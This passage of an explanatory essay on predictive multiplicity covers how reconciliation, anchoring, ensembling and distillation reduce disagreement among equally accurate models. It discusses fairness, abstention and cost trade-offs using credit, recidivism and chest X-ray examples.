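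Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. When it does, both models are at least as accurate as before and make nearly the same predictions on almost all inputs.

On this view, two equally accurate models that disagree a lot can't both be the best available. Both may be the best of their type, such as the best straight lines, but a corrected model can be of a different type. The four classifiers show how this works if we treat + as a probability of 1 and − as 0. The last three columns show the predictions the models agree on after each reconciliation.

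| Group | True label | Model a | Model b | a and b reconciled | Then with c | Then with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Models a and b disagree about groups (1,0) and (1,1). Model a predicts that everyone in them will repay and model b that no one will, but half do, so the data show that both models are wrong. After correction, both give everyone in the two groups a 50% chance of repaying. The models now agree completely, but they are still wrong about all 50 people. The remaining errors can be found only through the disagreements with models c and d.

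The guarantee also needs a lot of data that neither model trained on. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the models should agree to within $\epsilon = 0.1$ for all but $\alpha = 5\%$ of people, that expression is 800,000. The number needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. It is a worst-case figure, so much less data may be enough in practice.

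### Reconciliation in practice

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, were the first to implement the method, and they tested it on five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. Pairs of models with similar accuracy quickly came to make almost identical predictions. The researchers also reconciled larger collections one model after another. If only one model is accurate for a minority group, plain averaging may dilute its predictions, whereas reconciliation uses them to correct the other models, as long as the group is large enough to measure.

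Haghighat and colleagues adapted the idea in 2026 for collections of 25 good models built with several kinds of learning method. They counted two models as disagreeing about a person if the models' predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Their procedure repeatedly finds the pairs of models that disagree most and corrects whichever model in a pair does worse on the disputed cases. It keeps a correction only if it lowers the model's error on such cases in held-out data.

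| Dataset | Change in disagreement | Change in accuracy, compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| Folk Mobility (moving house) | −90.5% | +1.0% |
| Folk Travel (journey to work) | −96.1% | +2.6% |

Some of this agreement comes from the design, because each correction moves a model partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the original average of all 25. Moving towards the average would bring the models together even if the average were wrong, so their near-perfect agreement isn't evidence that their predictions are nearly perfect. The accuracy figures show that it did little harm here.

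Reconciliation also can't detect a bias that all the models share, since they don't disagree about it. To find such biases, Haghighat and colleagues compared each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar people and shifted predictions that were consistently too high or too low. This step reduced their measure of local error on all four datasets, but lowered accuracy by more than 2% on two of them. The measure is also questionable, because it gives better scores to predictions close to 0 or 1, and plain majority voting did better on it than any of the new methods.

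It may be possible to avoid much of the disagreement during training. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that for several methods, including some that build up a combination of many simple models, the expected squared difference between two independently trained models shrinks towards zero as a setting of the method changes. The argument relies on the midpoint of the two models. For any outcome $y$,

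$$\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(f_1-y)^2+(f_2-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

The midpoint's error is therefore lower than the average of the two models' errors, by a quarter of the squared difference between the models. If training already gets close to the lowest error that such combinations can reach, the two models can't be far apart. This argument doesn't apply to the four classifiers because averaging two of them doesn't give another straight-line classifier.

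### What reconciliation leaves open for one person

Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is no comfort to Kasey. They reply that after reconciliation there are so few such people that an institution can refer their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

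That is a reasonable policy, but people on whom the models agree may also have a complaint. In the example above, reconciling models a and b gives an applicant in group (1,0) a predicted 50% chance of repaying. Reconciling models a and c leaves the prediction at 100%, because both models approve that group. The prediction still depends on which two models the bank happened to train. Training more models would remove the difference in this small example, but real developers cannot know when they have trained enough.

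Two models that give nearly equal probabilities can still lead to different decisions, because their scores can fall on opposite sides of the bank's threshold. If both models give exactly 0.5, the bank still has to decide whether to lend, but it can tell the applicant that the data are inconclusive, which is more accurate than a flat refusal based on model b.

### Copying an ensemble into one model

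An ensemble of eight models takes about eight times as much computation to run as one model. Developers can avoid most of that computation through distillation, which trains a single new model, the student, to imitate the ensemble.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tests this on language models for a future in which computing power is plentiful and new text is scarce. The researchers trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models in each ensemble differed only in their seeds, and the ensemble averaged their scores for the next token. The best single model with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57. From the trend across sizes, the researchers estimated that even an infinitely large single model would have a loss of 3.43. An ensemble of three of the 300-million-weight models had a lower loss than that, and an ensemble of eight reached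 3.32.

Ensembles also helped when the researchers further trained a model with three billion weights on mathematical text. The average score on three mathematics tests was 35.8% for one model, 38.8% for two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight. Going from four models to eight doubled the computation but raised the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

To make the student, the researchers had the eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new model with 300 million weights on a mixture of this text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while needing an eighth of the compute to run. A student trained the same way from a single model of its own size reached a loss of about 3.43, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require an ensemble.

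A lower loss also doesn't make the student representative. Its training depends on a random seed, and the experiment measured how well students predict text, not whether two students would give the same answers. A bank that distilled its models' vote into one model would have to check how often the student's answer differs from the vote, particularly when the vote is close.

### What a vote leaves to chance

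An ensemble is itself one draw from all the ensembles the bank could have trained. If 60% of the individual models would approve an applicant, two models drawn at random disagree about that applicant 48% of the time. Two ensembles of 11 models, each deciding by majority vote, still disagree 37% of the time, and two ensembles of 101 disagree about 4% of the time. If ensembles abstain when too few of their models agree, two large ones will hardly ever give opposite answers, but there is a new borderline between getting an answer and being sent to review. For an applicant whom 86% of the individual models would approve, it is close to a coin toss whether at least 87 of 101 models agree and the applicant gets an automatic answer, or fewer agree and the application goes to review.

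The family may also include less variation than it appears to. The 100 BERT models in the auditing experiment all started from the same pretrained weights, so combining their votes could average out random variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. Models can also share mistakes for other reasons. When Lockfisch and colleagues let ensembles of medical models answer only if all members agreed, the answers generally became more accurate, but the ensembles still gave wrong answers on chest X-rays when every member made the same mistake.

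An ensemble can abstain more often for some groups than for others. On the census income data, Cooper and colleagues' first method abstained more often for men than for women, though such gaps were rare in their experiments. They argue that referring more people from one group may be better than deciding their cases arbitrarily, but referral helps those people only if the review is careful, prompt and unbiased. The benefit can also be uneven among people whose cases the ensemble does decide. On New York mortgage data, the version with two rounds of voting reduced false negatives for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants, but the gap between the two groups grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

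A vote can also be hard to explain to the person it affects. Three of the four classifiers refuse an applicant in group (0,0), and each implies different advice. Under model a, gaining either feature would lead to approval, while under model b only the second would help, and under model c only the first. In this case a simple rule describes the vote, which approves people with exactly one of the two features. With hundreds of features there may be no such rule, which is a problem for a lender that has to give reasons. Haghighat and colleagues suggest distilling the reconciled predictions into a model simple enough to read. The lender should then use that model for its decisions, because otherwise the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

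The computing required limits all these methods. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in about ten hours of computing, but training 101 BERT models, as Sellam and colleagues did, would occupy 16 specialised chips for more than a year. BERT is tiny by current standards. For the largest language models, training an ensemble from separate pretraining runs is rarely practical, so developers have to settle for varying the last stage of training.

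### When one model is enough

Training a second model shows roughly how many of the first model's answers a majority vote could change. On yes-or-no cases, two random models disagree with each other at least as often as a random model disagrees with the majority answer, and at most twice as often. The share of answers that a very large vote would change is therefore between half and all of the share on which two models disagree.

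Two of the chest X-ray models disagreed on 3.3% of cases, so a vote among the models would change between about 1.7% and 3.3% of one model's answers. Since each model was wrong about 17% of the time, even a vote that changed only wrong answers would remove at most a fifth of the mistakes. A hospital would probably gain more from better training labels than from 100 more models. It could use one model, report the 3.3% disagreement rate alongside the accuracy, and have doctors check the cases where the answer changes from model to model.

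To find those cases, the hospital needs more than one model at least some of the time. In the auditing experiment, consistency scores from five models were a better guide to which cases the 100 models disagreed about than scores from a single model, and scores from ten were only slightly better than scores from five. A hospital could therefore take its answers from one model and use four others to flag the cases for review. A company that sorts photographs and cares only about the total number of mistakes needs just one model.
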